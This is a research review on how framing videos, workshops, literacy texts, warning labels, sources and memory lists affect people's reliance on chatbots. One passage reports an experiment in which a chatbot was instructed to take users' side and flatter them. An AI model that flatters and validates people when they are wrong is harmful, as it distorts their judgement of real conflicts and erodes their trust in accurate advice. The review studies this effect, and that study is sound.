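Many of the habits described so far rest on a wrong idea of how chatbots work. Researchers have tried to change such habits by correcting the idea, using videos, short texts, school workshops and warning labels. These interventions have often changed what people say about chatbots, but have less often changed which answers people accept.

### Machine, tool or companion

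In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes long. One described language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another described them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how the models learn from data.

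In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own.

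The machine and tool videos did not reliably change these ratings. People already rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, so those ratings had little room to fall, but the cognitive ratings did have room. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 versus 4.47), although the three videos presented quite different views.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer, for example, included a claim that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by a claim that all diving in the area was banned.

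The companion video again led people to credit language models with more of a mind, but it did not make them rely on Theta more. Participants in all four groups chose Theta's answer 74% to 77% of the time. The machine video made a difference only when an answer contradicted itself. People who watched it accepted 57% of such answers, compared with 62% across all participants.

This extra caution could not have helped them find the wrong answers, because Theta's right answers contradicted themselves as often as its wrong ones. In real use, a contradiction may be a better clue that an answer is wrong. But the experiment shows that a belief about minds can be only loosely connected to a decision about a fact. Beliefs may matter more for other tasks. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's writing help after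 the researchers described values it might have.

### Teaching children and students

For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers had children build chatbots and choose their personalities. In interviews, they asked the children, among other things, what is "actually happening on its end" when a child corrects the chatbot by telling it the right answer. This question is a good test of whether a child, or an adult who trains an AI companion with praise, can distinguish a change in the conversation from a change in the model's weights.

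Children's stated views of chatbots may be a poor guide to how they use them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 six science problems to solve with a chatbot. The pupils first filled in a questionnaire on topics including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and considered its answers reliable. Their questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with how well they did on the problems (r = 0.01).

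Two days before the test, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. The pupils also practised judging replies and improving prompts on other subjects. Each test problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

| Behaviour in the test | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
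| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils doubled their rate of follow-up questions but gained only about one point in the final score. Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop combined an explanation of the mechanism with practice, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The workshop taught pupils to notice an inadequate question or reply, which is easier than noticing a false fact in an otherwise good reply.

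A smaller trial tested the effect of explanation without practice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, described its limitations and gave tips for using it. The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong on four of them.

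Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The text made them more suspicious of good answers, and they rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19%. Overall, they made the right decision about ChatGPT's advice 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the other group. With so few students, the trial could have missed a real benefit.

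Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials with better results, though neither used a chatbot like ChatGPT. In Chiang and Yin's trial, people who read a short warning that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data relied on it less when it was wrong. In Morrill and Noetel's, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Chiang and Yin's warning may have worked because people learned from it where to expect errors, which they would not learn from a general account of next-token prediction.

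Some lessons aim to change what people ask instead of which answers they accept. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images on Australian adults without university degrees. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT risky health questions without changing their willingness to ask safer ones. Puppart and Aru's text did not produce this selective caution. However, the trial measured intentions, which people may not act on when a symptom frightens them.

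### Knowing more and feeling surer

The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they did not use its advice any better. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, the topic most relevant to the puzzles. Adults show a similar pattern. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

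Chatbot errors can still mislead people who have had longer training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. For some of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

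The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People who could use the model got 9% of the questions right, while people who worked without AI got 27% right. Offering money for accuracy raised the score of people with the model only to 16%, so a lack of motivation explains only part of their errors.

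### Letting users look for the problems

People might learn more about a chatbot's faults by finding them than by reading about them. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair replies. The participants had 551 conversations with it and could flag anything that seemed wrong.

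Most participants chose subjects close to their everyday use. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, they often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for something illegal. Subtler faults, such as implicit bias or social manipulation, are much harder to find this way. Participants often didn't find the problems they expected, and many took this as a sign that the chatbot was reliable. They also judged it by its professional tone, speed and whether it gave sources.

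On the whole, people trusted the chatbot more after testing it, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it most at the start were less likely to flag anything. Someone who expects five faults and finds one has some reason to trust the chatbot more. But the participants averaged only about two conversations each. If a chatbot gives a biased answer to one relevant question in 20, a person who asks ten such questions has about a 60% chance of seeing no bias. A biased answer can also look harmless on its own, because the bias may appear only when the user changes a name or a nationality and compares the replies.

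Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose partly because people treated the replies as deliberate and reasoned. A person who refuses to help with a crime shows something about their character, so we expect them to refuse again. But a chatbot's refusal is only one of many replies it could have given, and it may depend on how the request was worded. So inviting people to test a chatbot can strengthen the belief the test was meant to correct, unless they also get some instruction in how to test it.

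### A truer theory or a better cue

Many educators and researchers argue that users need a more accurate account of how chatbots work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends correcting misconceptions through AI literacy programmes. It also recommends giving users plain summaries of how well a model performs, because most users learn nothing from a benchmark score of 85%.

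The best argument for correcting users' theories is that a good theory helps in situations that no warning covers. For example, a person who knows what the chatbot's context contains can work out when starting a new chat will help. Users also need this knowledge more for protecting their privacy than for catching wrong answers, because no error appears on the screen when they share a secret.

A better theory can also make strange behaviour less frightening. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Rapp and colleagues of how people react to nonsensical replies. Users with a background in computer science, or long experience of chatbots, treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, and some became afraid of AI in general.

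The opposing view is that people need reliable cues and controls while using a chatbot, because they can't work out which answers are wrong from an accurate theory alone. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them false, and the user has time to check 20. If she knows only that the model generates text and sometimes gets facts wrong, she may as well choose 20 at random, and she will catch two false answers on average. If the product marked 20 answers as doubtful, including eight of the false ones, she could catch eight by checking those 20 instead.

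The trials so far support the second view for factual questions, although few compare the two approaches directly. The Estonian students learned a correct theory and became more suspicious of right answers. A theory helps more when it predicts where errors will occur. For example, a user who knows that a model without search is likely to invent recent references has a reason to check those first.

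Cues can also mislead users. An apology from ChatGPT is a poor sign that the answer has improved, but in messages donated by 36 undergraduates, Ammari and colleagues found that apologies predicted increased use the following week more strongly than any kind of completed task did.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering three questions each with ChatGPT, to find out which features of an answer people use as cues. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases. In nine of those 13, the participant submitted the wrong answer, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

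The participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their answers in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight. Checking sources seemed to help more. One person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

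In the main experiment in August 2024, 308 US adults answered eight two-option questions with help from Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people chose the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
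| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. But when a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, as it often does when a chatbot searches the web, people accepted it almost as often as a wrong answer with neither.

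Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they had not, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also better than many users get, because the researchers had checked that all the pages were real and relevant. People can also be impressed by sources they don't read. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without, although those who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less.

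Contradictions were another useful cue that an answer was wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of its explanations for right answers did. One reply stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make it about half. People still accepted 70% of the contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions arose by chance in a few questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

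Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight such contradictions. Software might find them more reliably than a hurried reader, but it would miss every false answer that contains no contradiction.

### Warnings, expressions of doubt and memory lists

A general warning on the screen is the simplest correction, and it seems to do very little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. The students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. They ignored most of the advice even without a warning, so a warning had little room to make them more cautious.

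*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about flattery more clearly, with people who were more open to influence. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Throughout the chat, some saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human. Others saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and some of these banners added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

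Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. This is discouraging for those who hope such reminders will protect users of AI companions, though these conversations lasted only eight turns. The warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and rate it as less objective, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to apologise. People also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through that feeling, and they cite earlier research in which insincere flattery from people influenced those who saw through it. They worry that warnings could give a false sense of protection.

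Specific cues look more promising than general warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle false answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a study they cite by Cabrera and colleagues, people caught more errors in three kinds of task when they had a description of where the system tended to fail. Such a description gives people a small, accurate folk theory when they can use it. Most of the experiments in the review measured only whether people accepted an answer, so it is hard to tell from them whether a cue made people doubt the answer, check it or simply guess differently.

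A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing. In some experiments, highlighting words the model gave a low probability also changed people's behaviour. The usefulness of these cues depends on the model's calibration. If a model expresses as much doubt about its right answers as its wrong ones, it will make users suspicious of both, as the Estonian text did.

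Memory lists correct a different belief, that a chatbot saves only what the user asks it to save. Users can open the list to see and delete what the product has stored, without understanding contexts and weights. But they could also conclude that deleting an entry removes every copy, when the original chat may remain. The effects of memory lists on users seem much less studied than those of sources or warnings. A useful trial would give the list to a random half of new users, ask everyone to remove one fact about themselves, and count how many in each group also delete the chat it came from.
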